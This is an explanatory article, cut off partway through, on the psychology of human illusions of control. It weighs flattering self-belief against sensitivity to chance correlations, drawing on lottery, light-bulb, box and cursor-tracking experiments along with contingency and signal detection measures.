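# Illusions of control: flattering belief or sensitivity to chance correlations?

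## What is an illusion of control, and which two explanations compete?

An illusion of control is a mistaken judgement that one influences an outcome. Researchers have studied these illusions since the 1960s, using lotteries, card games and buttons that may or may not switch on a light, and they still disagree about what produces them.

Pedestrian crossings are an everyday example. According to the BBC's *Does pressing the pedestrian crossing button actually do anything?*, people at the corner of Regent Street and Cavendish Place in London wait 105 seconds in mid-afternoon between the red man and the green man, whether or not anyone presses the button. Between midnight and 07:00, the button does stop the traffic. Luo (2004), in *For Exercise in New York Futility, Push Button*, reported that more than 2,500 of New York's 3,250 walk buttons did nothing. Suppose a woman presses a button that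 does nothing every morning, sees the walk signal come on, and believes her press made it come sooner. How did she come to believe this?

Yon, Bunce and Press (2020), in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, compare two explanations for the pedestrian's illusion. On the grandiosity hypothesis, people hold a general belief in their own control whatever the evidence, so she would take credit for the signal even if its timing bore no relation to her presses. On the sensitivity hypothesis, people track how well outcomes match their actions, and are sometimes misled because some matches arise by chance. On some mornings the signal comes on a second after she presses, just as it might if the button worked, and she cannot tell the difference from the kerb.

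The crossing is a less clear example than it looks, because people can press a button without believing that it works. One hospital employee told Luo, "The sign says push, so I push. I think it works." Her belief came at least partly from the sign, a source that neither hypothesis covers. A retired professor had guessed that the buttons did nothing but sometimes pressed anyway, in case it saved her two seconds. She was under no illusion, and pressing was sensible, since it takes almost no effort and about 750 of the city's buttons did work. At a British crossing away from any junction, traffic keeps flowing until somebody presses, as The Conversation's *Does pushing the walk button help you cross the street faster?* explains. Experimenters can therefore learn little about people's beliefs from behaviour alone, and have to ask them.

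### What the experiments measure

Experimenters have measured illusions of control in three main ways. One is to ask people how well they expect to do in a game of chance. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, introduced the term and defined it as an expectation of personal success that is higher than the objective odds warrant. Researchers using this method let people choose a lottery ticket, or hand them one, and then ask how likely they think they are to win, how much they would bet, or what price they would sell the ticket for.

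Other researchers have participants rate how much control a button gave them over an outcome, such as a light coming on. On each of a series of trials, the participant presses the button or doesn't, and the light sometimes comes on. The participant gives the rating at the end, often on a scale from none to complete. A third group asks for a yes-or-no judgment after each event. In *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2024) had people gain or lose points, sometimes because of their own response and sometimes regardless of it, and then choose between "I did it" and "I didn't do it".

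Ratings and yes-or-no answers are both agency judgements, or reports of having caused or controlled an event. Psychologists distinguish these reports from the sense of agency, the experience of making something happen. The two can differ. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe slot machines with a "stopper" button that brakes the reels. The machine fixes the result when the reels start to spin, yet many gamblers report a compelling feeling of having caused the win. A gambler who knew how the machine worked might have that feeling and still answer "no" when asked whether they had caused the win.

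A result on one of these measures need not carry over to another. For example, Langer's participants asked for more money to sell a lottery ticket they had chosen than one they had been given, and she took this as a sign that they thought the chosen ticket was more likely to win. But Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion* that the choosers may have liked the football player pictured on the ticket, or feared they would regret selling a winner. Neither motive involves a belief about the odds or control.

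People can sincerely believe that one option has better odds without believing that they influence the outcome. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, told 3,064 people that a prize was equally likely to be in any of three boxes. Among those who gave their estimates before anyone had selected a box, 21% gave the boxes unequal odds. They were wrong about the odds, but they had not yet done anything they could think had influenced the result. Conversely, someone can claim full control over a light yet expect to fail to switch it on when it matters.

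The form of the question also affects how much illusion a study finds. Klusowski and colleagues ran one experiment with three equally likely boxes in which some participants typed in a probability for each box. Of those who had picked their own box, 17% gave it better odds than chance, compared with 10% of those who had received one from the computer. Other participants only ticked "more likely", "equally likely" or "less likely", and the figures were 5% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ratings of control can also exaggerate the illusion. When the true answer is "none" and the scale starts at "none", participants can only err upwards. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* describes this bias. A rating given at the end of a series also depends on memory, so Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro (2013), in *Success-slope effects on the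 illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, measured how many successes people remembered separately from how much control they claimed.

Definitions of the illusion of control have changed along with the measures. Polak, Stasiuk and Chodzyńska (2023), in *Who Do I (Not) Ask to Play my Lottery?*, collect some that centre on skill, some on ritual and superstition, and some on any belief that one's chances are better than they are. A meta-analysis, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013), found a fairly large average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, but the measures varied so much that the experiments may have studied different kinds of phenomena. The choice of measure also affects how plausible each hypothesis is. Someone who prices a lottery ticket before the draw has no outcome to match with an action, only memories of earlier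 draws, so chance correlations can have little influence. Yon and colleagues grant that grandiose assumptions may be at work in cases like this. The sensitivity hypothesis is most plausible, and easiest to test, when people make a yes-or-no judgement after each event.

### How far an outcome depends on an action

Showing that a judgement of control is mistaken requires a measure of how much control the person had. For events that either happen or do not, the usual measure is contingency (ΔP), the probability of the outcome when the person acts minus its probability when they do not.

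ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

It runs from −1 to +1, as *Context and Time in Causal Learning* explains. At +1 the outcome always follows the action and never comes without it. At zero the action makes no difference, and below zero it makes the outcome less likely. The woman at the crossing might record 80 mornings, pressing the button on some and not on others, and note whether the walk signal came on within 50 seconds.

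| | Signal within 50 seconds | No signal within 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed | 30 | 30 |
| Did not press | 10 | 10 |

The signal came promptly on 30 of the 60 mornings when she pressed the button and on 10 of the 20 when she did not, so ΔP = 30/60 − 10/20 = 0. A casual observer might still think the button worked, since 30 of the 40 prompt signals followed a press, but that is only because she pressed so often.

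Suppose instead that in her first eight mornings she pressed the button on four and got a prompt signal on three of them, and held back on four and got a prompt signal on one. ΔP is then 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5, even though the button has no effect. This is a chance correlation. If the signal comes promptly half the time whatever she does, the probability of a ΔP of 0.5 or more in eight such mornings is 37/256, or about one in seven. A person who judges from eight mornings will therefore sometimes be wrong even if her reasoning is sound.

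Someone who presses every time cannot calculate ΔP at all. She never sees what the signal does without a press, so the bottom row of her table stays empty and the second term of ΔP is zero divided by zero. Yon and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in many laboratory studies, where experimenters design the contingency to be zero but participants, who act nearly all the time, experience a positive correlation.

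People respond to contingency when they can observe it. In an experiment by Shanks and Dickinson, which *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits* describes, an outcome followed a button press with a probability of 0.85 in every group, and the groups differed only in how often it came without a press. Ratings of control followed the difference between the two probabilities, so participants were not just counting successes after a press. Supporters of the grandiosity hypothesis can accept this result, because they claim that something else influences judgments of control in addition to contingency.

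### Hits, false alarms and bias

ΔP describes the world. To describe the person, researchers borrow from signal detection theory, a method that psychologists developed for studying how people pick out faint signals from noise. It requires some trials on which the participant has control and some on which she does not. A hit is a report of control when she has it. A false alarm is a report of control when she does not. From the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F one computes two numbers:

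d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.98) is 2.05 and z(0.30) is −0.52. The first number, d′, is discriminability, which is how well a person's reports distinguish having control from not having it. It is zero for someone who says "yes" equally often with and without control. The second, c, is bias, the overall tendency to report control. A negative c means the person reports control too readily.

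Consider two invented participants, Anna and Ben, who each judge 100 trials on which a button works and 100 on which it does not.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.58 | −0.76 |

Anna and Ben have the same false alarm rate, so a study that used only trials without control would find them equally prone to the illusion. But Anna makes false alarms because she is poor at telling trials with control from trials without it, and she misses real control just as often as she claims it wrongly. Ben tells the trials apart well but leans towards "yes". Real participants can resemble Ben. Those tested by Gomes-Ng and colleagues answered correctly on about 80% of trials and were still biased towards "I did it".

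Yon and colleagues dispute the natural reading of Ben's negative c as grandiosity. Suppose that Ben says "yes" whenever the light comes on within a second of his press. This happens on 98 trials in 100 when the button works, and by chance on 30 in 100 when it does not. This rule alone produces every number in Ben's row, and it involves no opinion about his own powers. Ben could also produce the same row if he thought highly of himself and said "yes" whenever he was in doubt.

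### What each hypothesis predicts

We can tell these two Bens apart by looking at which trials produce their false alarms. Suppose a participant makes 27 false alarms in 90 trials without control, and we sort the trials into three groups of 30 by how closely the outcome happened to match the action. If the false alarms come purely from a general readiness to report control, they should be spread evenly, about nine to a group. If they come purely from tracking matches, they should cluster among the closest matches, with perhaps 24 in that group, three in the middle group and none among the poorest matches. Yon and colleagues did this kind of sorting with people who judged whether a dot on a screen was following their hand. Their method, reverse correlation, uses the chance features of each trial to predict the response.

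Clustering of false alarms on close matches does not alone refute the grandiosity hypothesis, though. In the version that Yon and colleagues tested, people track matches but also lean towards claiming control. They would still make more false alarms on close matches, and their bias would show up as extra false alarms when the match was poor. A harder problem is deciding how close a match should be to count as control. A person with a low standard may have an inflated view of herself, or she may have learned that many things people really do influence, such as a temperamental friend or an unreliable coffee machine, respond only some of the time.

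Both hypotheses could be true, for different people, in different situations, or within one judgement. Yon and colleagues present their result as a proof of concept that sensitivity to chance correlations can produce the illusion, and leave open whether it always does.

The terms "accurate", "unbiased" and "rational" are easily confused in this debate. A judgement is accurate if it fits the facts. A set of judgements is unbiased if it does not lean towards either answer, so that c is zero. A judgement is rational if it is a reasonable response to the information the person had. Anna is unbiased and right on 70% of her trials, while Ben is biased and right on 84%. If Ben uses his one-second rule, the light meets it on 128 trials, and the button was working on 98 of those. "Yes" therefore has a 77% chance of being correct whenever the light meets the rule, so it is the more reasonable answer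 even on the 30 trials where it turns out to be false.

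## Why did psychologists blame flattering beliefs, and has that evidence held up?

The grandiosity hypothesis became influential mostly because of experiments from the 1970s. Psychologists reported that people put a higher price on a lottery ticket they had picked themselves, and that most students overestimated their control over a light while depressed students judged it accurately. By the late 1980s, some psychologists argued that inflated beliefs about control keep people mentally healthy. According to Yon and colleagues, findings like these led many researchers to conclude that people are often insensitive to what their actions achieve and rely instead on grandiose beliefs about their influence.

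### Cues of skill in games of chance

Langer thought people confuse luck with skill because the two are often hard to separate in ordinary life. A tennis player does better if she chooses her own racket, knows the court, practises and faces a weak opponent. Langer predicted that if a game of pure chance included choice, familiarity, involvement or competition, people would become more confident of winning, even though none of these could affect the result.

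Her best-known experiment tested the effect of choice. An experimenter sold office workers $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. According to Clark and Wohl, 27 buyers picked a card from an array, and the experimenter gave 26 others a card matched to one picked by someone in the first group. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back and asked each person to name a price. The people who had chosen their tickets asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

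Presson (1997), in *The multidimensionality of illusory judgments*, describes how Langer tested the effect of competition on betting. Thirty-six men each drew cards against an accomplice of the experimenter, betting up to 25 cents on each of four rounds, and the higher card won. Men who faced an awkward accomplice, with a nervous twitch and a jacket too small for him, bet more than men who faced a well-dressed, confident one. In another experiment, people whose lottery tickets bore letters of the alphabet were less willing than people with unfamiliar symbols to swap them for tickets in a lottery with better odds. To test involvement, Langer revealed a ticket's three numbers either over several days or all at once. When she then offered a ticket with better odds, 64% of those who had waited for their numbers kept the old ticket, against 32% of the others.

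Langer's explanation is only partly about flattery. Wohl and Enzle (2002), in *The Deployment of Personal Luck*, describe her illusion of control as two errors, in which people believe that a chance event is controllable and that they have the ability to control it. Only the second error requires them to think too well of themselves, because the first is a mistake about the game.

Langer came closer to the grandiosity hypothesis in a companion paper with Roth, also from 1975. They asked people to predict 30 coin tosses and rigged the feedback so that everyone seemed to get 15 right. Some people had most of their successes in the first half, some in the second half, and the rest had them evenly spread. People with early successes rated their ability higher and claimed to have made more correct predictions. Langer and Roth argued that people decide early whether a task takes skill, and that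 those who start badly are content to put it down to luck. They wrote that "the motivation to see events as controllable is so strong" that a fairly consistent run of wins is enough to create the illusion.

The results are weaker than the explanation suggests. People with early successes predicted that they would get 54 of the next 100 tosses right on average, compared with 51 for those with evenly spread successes and 49 for those with late ones. Sweeney, Benassi and Drevno repeated the experiment in 1980 and compared the predictions with the 50 expected by chance. The early-success group's predictions did not differ reliably from 50, but the late-success group's were reliably lower, so the gap between the groups came from people who were too pessimistic. Presson points out that Langer defined the illusion as an expectation above the objective odds, but only compared groups of people with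 one another. The effect of early success is also uncertain, since Ejova and colleagues found that people claimed most control when their success rate rose over time.

### Depressed students and the green light

In 1979 Alloy and Abramson published four experiments that seemed to link the illusion to mental health. They asked depressed and nondepressed students to judge how much control a button gave them over a green light, and varied the real amount of control from problem to problem. In one problem with no control, the light came on in 75% of trials whether or not the student pressed the button, so ΔP was 0.75 − 0.75 = 0.

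Alloy and Abramson were testing the theory of learned helplessness, according to which people become depressed when they learn that their actions make no difference. The theory implied that depressed students would underestimate their control, but they judged it accurately in all four experiments. The nondepressed students overestimated their control when an uncontrollable light came on often or when they wanted it to come on, and underestimated it when they did control an outcome they did not want.

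Claiming too much credit for good outcomes and too little for bad ones looks like a self-serving bias, which is why this experiment became so important to the grandiosity hypothesis. *Sadder but wiser?* in Jordan News reported that a later team failed to replicate the second of the four experiments. But the result for frequent outcomes isn't obviously flattering. A light that comes on three times in four will usually come on after a press, and a student who gives too much weight to those coincidences will overestimate how much the button controls the light, even if she has no particular opinion of herself.

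In *Let me take the wheel*, Tobias-Webb, Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues (2016) used a version of the task that can compare the two influences. In four blocks of 40 trials, 78 Cambridge undergraduates tried to switch on a light bulb. They never controlled the bulb, which came on in either 25% or 75% of trials. They either earned 5 pence each time it lit up or lost 5 pence each time it didn't. After every block they rated their control from 0 to 100.

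| Mean rating of control | Bulb lit on 25% of trials | Bulb lit on 75% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5p gained when it lit | 15.1 | 43.1 |
| 5p lost when it did not | 8.9 | 34.6 |

All four ratings should have been zero. Raising the frequency of the light added about 27 points on average, while playing to win money rather than to avoid losing it added only about seven. Students wanted the bulb to light up either way, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare wanted with unwanted outcomes.

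### The case for positive illusions

In 1988 Taylor and Brown turned findings like Langer's and Alloy and Abramson's into a general theory. They argued that mentally healthy people typically see themselves too favourably, exaggerate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic about the future. They claimed that these "positive illusions" help people to be happy, care about others and do creative and productive work. They also claimed that the illusions are especially useful when someone faces criticism or failure, because they protect self-esteem.

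Presson notes that critics such as Colvin and Block rejected the general claim but accepted that an illusion can spare a person from facing threatening facts about herself. Some experimental evidence also supports the idea that believing in control is good for people. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can provoke severe anxiety. Some had a dial and were told it would lower the carbon dioxide. The dial did nothing, but these patients felt less anxious and had fewer symptoms of panic.

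The patients with the dial believed it worked because the experimenter had told them so. The experiment therefore shows that a false belief in control can be comforting, but not that people come to hold such beliefs because they are comforting. Taylor and Brown's theory also requires the second claim, which some writers have tried to support with evolutionary arguments. The benefits also depend on the situation. Clark and Wohl point out that the same belief can keep people gambling and losing when they bet money on games with a built-in advantage for the house.

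### How large the effect is, and what it depends on

In 1996 Presson and Benassi published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They found smaller effects when experimenters asked people directly how much control they had than when they inferred a belief in control from something else, such as confidence in winning. Benassi, Sweeney and Drevno had seen the same pattern in 1979, when they asked students to make a die land on a chosen colour by concentrating on it. Factors meant to induce the illusion raised the students' confidence more than their ratings of control.

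Presson explains the difference using Langer's idea that "intrusions of reality" weaken the illusion. Asking someone how much control she has over a die may remind her that she is playing a game of chance. Alternatively, indirect measures may show larger effects because they also pick up motives unrelated to control, such as liking the picture on a ticket.

A later meta-analysis by Stefan and David, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.75. This is a substantial effect, since a typical person in the group exposed to skill cues would score higher than about 73% of the comparison group. But because the experiments used different measures, the average cannot show which belief, if any, the skill cues changed.

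### Does choosing make people expect to win?

Clark and Wohl recount that Ladouceur's team in Quebec had early difficulty reproducing Langer's effects on confidence ratings and betting, using coin tosses and dice. A study with regular gamblers was inconclusive. The team then asked experienced gamblers to think aloud while they played a slot machine or roulette, and classified most of what they said as irrational or erroneous. Kühberger and colleagues (1995) tried to replicate the effects of Langer and of another group in four experiments, and all four failed. According to *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, they also noted that nobody had published a replication of the lottery-ticket experiment in social psychology or decision theory.

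Other researchers doubted that people keep their lottery tickets because they overestimate their chances of winning. Bar-Hillel and Neter gave students lottery tickets and then offered to exchange each one for another ticket plus a little money. Fewer than half agreed, but over 90% accepted the same offer with pens. In further tests, they ruled out the explanations that students overestimated their own ticket's chances or had grown attached to it. They attributed the reluctance to regret, since a student who swaps her ticket may later learn that it won, while swapping a pen carries no such risk.

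Klusowski and colleagues tested the effect of choice in 17 experiments on 10,825 people, using measures that regret could not distort so easily. They registered their analysis plans in advance, and had expected the effect to be robust. In the first experiment, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of them. On a scale from 1 to 9, choosers rated how likely they felt they were to win at 5.49 on average, and non-choosers at 5.45. It made no difference whether the computer had already drawn the winning number. In the third experiment, people could bet any part of a 50-cent bonus on their number, and both groups bet 21 cents.

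They then tried a roulette wheel, a lottery whose odds were hard to work out, and two lotteries whose odds nobody had been told. They also used chocolates that looked identical, and asked people how much they expected to enjoy the one they had picked or received. None of these first nine experiments showed a reliable benefit of choice. No confidence interval included an effect larger than 0.35 standard deviations, and most had upper limits below that.

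In their tenth experiment, Klusowski and colleagues tested whether the measures were too crude to pick up a difference. For half of the participants, every number had a 35% chance of winning, so choosing made no difference. For the other half, the chances ran from 10% for the number one to 60% for the number six, so those who could choose could improve their odds. When choice was useless, choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents. When it was useful, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers 20, so people's bets did respond to control when they had some.

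After eleven failures, the researchers found an effect of choice when they hid a $1 prize in one of several boxes and asked people to type in the probability that their box contained it. In a lottery with three boxes, people who chose their box put its probability at 35.6% on average, compared with 32.1% for those who didn't choose. Most people in both groups gave the correct answer, and the difference came from a minority who thought some boxes were luckier than others.

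Klusowski and colleagues argue that choosing did not cause this minority's belief. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 80 think the three boxes are equally likely to win, and the other 20 each give a favourite box a 50% chance and the other two boxes 25% each. If everyone chooses, the 20 pick their favourites, and the average estimate for one's own box is (80 × 33.3 + 20 × 50)/100 = 36.7%. If a computer hands out the boxes, only a third of the 20 get their favourite, and the average is 33.3%. Choosers appear more confident by more than three percentage points, about the size of the real effect, even though nobody has changed their mind about any box.

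People's ratings of their favourite box, whether or not they ended up with it, can distinguish this account from Langer's. If choosing creates confidence, people who have chosen should rate their favourite higher than people who have not yet chosen or never get to. The last two experiments tested this by asking some participants for their estimates before anyone had selected a box. Monson and colleagues later repeated the final experiment with about five times as many people and counted how many gave the boxes unequal odds.

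| | Before any selection | After choosing a box | After receiving a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klusowski and colleagues, experiment 16: average estimate for favourite box | 39.9% | 38.4% | 39.7% |
| Klusowski and colleagues, experiment 17: average estimate for favourite box | 38.0% | 37.3% | 40.6% |
| Monson and colleagues: people giving unequal odds | 20.7% | 22.0% | 22.2% |

Choosing produced no increase in any of the three. Monson and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Their results were 50 times more probable if choosers and people who received a box held such beliefs equally often than if they did not. When they compared choosers with people who had not yet selected anything, the results were 22 times more probable if the two groups held such beliefs equally often.

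Clark and Wohl accept that choosing changes very little in these experiments, but they suspect that Klusowski and colleagues attacked a straw man. People who play real lotteries pick family birthdays because they think those numbers are special, or avoid 1-2-3-4-5-6 because they wrongly think it is less likely to come up. In both cases, they say, the belief guides the choice, and choosing is one of many things that can amplify a nearly magical belief that the game involves more than chance. Both sides now say that the belief comes before the choice. They still disagree about whether choosing then strengthens the belief, and in the box experiments it did not.

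There is some contrary evidence. In the first of their three studies, Wohl and Enzle found that people who had a choice in a game of chance felt luckier and rated their chance of winning higher. In the other two, participants acted as though they could pass their own luck to a wheel of fortune. Wohl and Enzle also reported that people were willing to let a lucky person play for them. Polak and colleagues failed to reproduce that last effect in three experiments. Their participants were largely indifferent between a random number generator and a lucky or capable stand-in, although they avoided an unlucky one.

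A single online game for a dollar may also be too dull to produce the illusion. Monson and colleagues allow that people might need more time or a more engaging game before choice affects them, and neither team tested competition, familiarity or physical involvement. Tobias-Webb and colleagues cite an older field study in which craps players were more likely to bet, and bet more, when they threw the dice themselves. The players may have expected to win on their own throws, or they may have found throwing more fun.

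The most famous experiment behind the grandiosity hypothesis therefore no longer supports it. Other explanations can account for the higher price people put on a ticket they chose, and choosing does not seem to make them expect more success. It is less clear whether Langer's wider claim about skill cues holds up, because the large experiments tested only one of the cues.

### Superstition as an alternative

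In the box experiments, between a fifth and a third of people gave unequal odds before anyone had selected a box. Klusowski and colleagues could not say why, but suggested past experience, superstition or distrust of the experimenter.

Monson and colleagues measured superstition by asking people how far they agreed with 11 statements, for example that horoscopes are right too often for it to be a coincidence, or that black magic exists. They call this passive superstition, a belief that fate or the stars determine what happens, as opposed to a belief in rituals or lucky charms that one uses to bring about a result. Each extra point on the scale, which runs from 11 to 55, multiplied the odds of giving unequal estimates by about 1.09, so ten extra points would multiply them by about 2.4.

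People who had gambled in the past year were no more likely than others to favour a box, but among gamblers, unequal estimates became more common as gambling problems became more severe. Compared with people who did not gamble, and after accounting for superstition, people at high risk of a gambling disorder had 1.8 times the odds of giving unequal estimates, while recreational gamblers had two-thirds the odds. These correlations do not show whether superstition leads to problem gambling or results from it.

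Stable superstitions of this kind exist, and they persist even when people are clearly told that the odds are equal. But they fit the grandiosity hypothesis poorly. For example, one of the 11 statements that Monson and colleagues used is about often feeling powerless over one's own life because fate decides, and agreeing with that does not express an inflated view of one's own powers.

One finding does not fit the account in which people simply choose the box they already favour. Superstitious people gave higher estimates to a box they had chosen, as that account predicts, but they also gave somewhat higher estimates to a box the computer had assigned to them. Perhaps some of them took the assignment itself as a sign. Monson and colleagues' analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

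### Paying for control that does nothing

If people really believe they can influence a game of chance, they should be willing to pay for the opportunity. Earlier evidence on this was mixed. In a study by Grou and Tabak, 67% of participants chose to roll a die themselves when it was free, but only 12% would pay extra to do so.

Tobias-Webb and colleagues had the same students who had judged the light bulb play a card game. On each of 54 rounds, the computer dealt 13 cards face down around a wheel. A white segment and a red segment each covered one, three or five cards. A student won £1 if the ace turned up under the white segment and lost £1 if it turned up under the red. The segments were fixed in a third of the rounds. Students could rotate them for free in another third, and for 10 pence in the rest. Rotating a segment does not change how many cards it covers, so it cannot change the odds.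 The computer had fixed the number of wins in advance, so paying to rotate the segments only reduced a student's final bonus.

The students paid to rotate the segments in 19% of the rounds where rotating wasn't free. Of the 78 students, 50 paid at least once, including 28 who paid five times or more. When rotating was free, 88% did it at least once. Students were about 3.5 points more confident of winning, on a scale from 0 to 100, when they rotated the segments than when the segments were fixed. Afterwards most said that moving the segments had given them little extra control, with an average answer of 1.9 on a scale from 1 (no more control) to 5. Answers were higher among students who had paid more often.

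Paying is better evidence of a belief than an asking price, because it costs the student money. It isn't conclusive, since a bored student might pay 10 pence just for something to do. But on the light-bulb task, students who paid more often also claimed more control. The correlation was 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the differences between students. This suggests that some people are more prone than others to see control where there is none, across two different tasks.

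This does not seem to depend strongly on a general belief in one's own powers. Tobias-Webb and colleagues also gave the students a questionnaire on how far they thought their lives depended on their own behaviour, on powerful other people or on chance. Students who put more down to their own behaviour did not pay more often, gain more confidence from rotating the segments or claim more control over the bulb. Only one of the 12 correlations was reliable, and it was unexpected, as students who thought that chance ruled their lives gained more confidence. One result in 12 could easily be a fluke. With 78 students, the study could have missed a weak link between a general belief in control and the illusion, but a strong one should have shown up.

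### Judging a button and guessing an outcome

Presson's dissertation gives another reason to separate overrated control from inflated expectations of success. He gave 91 female undergraduates three standard tasks. In one, they judged whether pressing a key switched on a light, which came on about 75% of the time whether or not they pressed it. In the others, they guessed coin tosses and tried to influence a die with their minds. Students who thought they had done well with the die also expected to do well at guessing coins and claimed more control over the die. These answers had almost no relation to how much they overrated their control over the light, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.08. In a second study with 182 students, judgements about the key and light were again separate from expectations about coins and dice.

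Belief in the paranormal was also linked to the illusion in the die task, but not clearly in the key task. Students with strong paranormal beliefs thought they had succeeded in 11.3 of 20 attempts with the die, and sceptical students thought they had succeeded in 9.7. Both groups had actually succeeded in ten. With the key, believers overrated the connection by 14.6 points out of 100 and sceptics by 12.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Presson concluded that there are at least two kinds of illusion, one based on prior beliefs and one on judging contingencies.

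Believers and sceptics alike therefore overrated the key. Part of the error may come from the scale, which started at "no relation" and only went up. Part also seems to depend on how often the students pressed the key. Those who pressed more overrated it more, with a correlation of 0.32, and Tobias-Webb and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.23 with their light bulb. This could be because people who feel in control press more, which would fit the grandiosity hypothesis. But someone who presses on nearly every trial also rarely sees the light come on without a press, and may overrate the key for that reason alone.

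## What did the cursor experiment find about agency and chance correlations?

The students who judged lights in the studies by Presson and by Tobias-Webb and colleagues never had control over them, so we can't tell from their errors whether they were biased towards claiming control or just poor at judging it. Yon and colleagues gave people control on half of the trials and used a motion tracker to record how closely each outcome matched the action.

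### The task

Forty-eight adults with an average age of 23 sat in front of a monitor, wearing glasses that blocked their view of their hands. An infrared tracker recorded their hand movements. At the start of each trial, participants used their palm to move a white dot on the screen into a start zone and held it there for two seconds. A ring then appeared, and they moved their hand anticlockwise in a circle. They had practised making about one full turn in the two-second trial.

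On control trials, the dot kept following the participant's hand. On the other trials, the computer waited until she began to move and then replayed a randomly chosen path from an earlier trial. After each trial, she used her left thumb to answer "yes" or "no" to whether she had controlled the dot's path. Each participant judged 300 trials in random order, and the researchers had told them that the two kinds of trial were equally likely.

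Because her hand was hidden, a participant had to compare the dot's movement, which she saw, with her hand's movement, which she felt. If the dot left the ring, whether she or the computer was moving it, she got an error message, gave no judgement and repeated the trial later. Yon and colleagues added this rule so that the success or failure of the movement would not influence her answer. The dot had stayed in the ring on every trial she judged, so a participant who liked to take credit for success had equal reason to do so on all of them.

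ΔP cannot measure control here because participants moved on every trial, so there were no trials without movement to compare. The evidence for control was how closely the dot followed the hand within a single trial.

### Claiming control too often

Participants reported control on 88% of the trials where they had it and 36% of those where they did not. Someone with exactly these rates would answer as follows.

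| | Said she had control | Said she did not |
|---|---|---|
| 150 trials with control | 132 | 18 |
| 150 trials without control | 54 | 96 |

On average, participants were right on 228 of 300 trials (76%). They claimed control on 186 trials (62%), although they knew that they had it on only half, and they wrongly claimed control three times as often as they wrongly denied it. The false alarm rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so some people probably claimed control on more than half of the trials where they had none.

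Yon and colleagues report an average d′ of 1.24 and an average c of −0.71, which suggests that people could tell the two kinds of trial apart and also leaned towards claiming control. However, applying the standard formulas to the average hit rate (88%) and false alarm rate (36%) gives a d′ of 1.53 and a c of −0.41. The main text does not explain the difference, and the exact calculation is in the supplementary methods. Both values of c indicate a bias towards claiming control, but the size of c is a poor basis for comparing this experiment with others.

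Even a reliable c would not show where the bias came from. Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, showed this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer or shorter depending on which way the tails at its ends point. They simulated ten observers who judged whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). The observers had no preference for either answer and said "long" whenever the line looked longer than 6 cm. The tails made each line look 13% longer or shorter. This shifted c and left d′ unchanged, even though only the apparent length had changed.

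The negative c in the cursor experiment could likewise come from a readiness to answer "yes", or from dots that seemed to follow the hand more closely than they did. The grandiosity hypothesis depends on the first explanation, or on a reason why flattering beliefs would change what people perceive.

### False alarms in vision

Yon and colleagues took their alternative explanation from research on vision. In a typical detection experiment, people look for a faint target in visual noise, like the static on an old television, and sometimes report a target when they have seen only noise. Yon and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Wyart, Nobre and Summerfield, who found that people tended to make these false alarms when the noise happened to resemble the target. Older theories had treated false alarms as guesses.

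This finding relies on reverse correlation, the method that Yon and colleagues used. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* (Pilipenko, McGowan and Samaha, 2026) is a recent example of the method. Six people each judged 6,020 images, shown for eight milliseconds each. Half of the images contained a faint patch of vertical stripes in noise, and the rest contained only noise. The researchers measured how much striped pattern each image contained at each width and tilt, then estimated how much each pattern pushed people towards answering "yes". The estimates were highest for patterns close to the stripes that people were looking for, and fell as the patterns became less similar to them.

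Reverse correlation works even when there is never a target. According to *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness*, researchers have shown people pure noise, asked them whether an object was present, and recovered the shape of the expected object from the noise patterns that accompanied "present" answers. Every "present" answer was wrong, but people's errors depended on the noise they saw.

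Yon and colleagues argue that judging one's control is like detecting whether something is present. A person judging whether a line tilts left or right can look for evidence of either answer, but a person judging whether there is a line at all looks for evidence that it is there, and concludes that it isn't if she finds too little. Evidence of control likewise ranges from no match between action and outcome to a perfect match. They add that people tend to have less insight into their judgements of absence than of presence, which may affect how well they notice what they cannot control.

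People do not always lean towards "yes" in detection tasks, which limits the comparison. Pilipenko and colleagues also used a target on half of the trials, but their participants leaned slightly towards "no" (d′ = 1.54, c = 0.25). People in the cursor task leaned towards "yes", and the two tasks differ in too many ways to say why.

The 2012 experiment also makes it harder to separate sensitivity to evidence from prior belief. When a cue told people that a target was likely, they made more false alarms, and their false alarms depended more closely on how much the noise resembled the target. Because expectation can make people respond more strongly to a resemblance, false alarms that cluster on close matches may still partly reflect prior beliefs. Blackburne, Frith and Yon (2025) found a similar effect in *Communicated priors tune the perception of control* when they told people to expect control.

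### From the match to the answer

For each trial, Yon and colleagues calculated the cross-correlation between the paths of the hand and the dot, which measures how closely the two moved together in space and time. It is 1 when the paths match perfectly.

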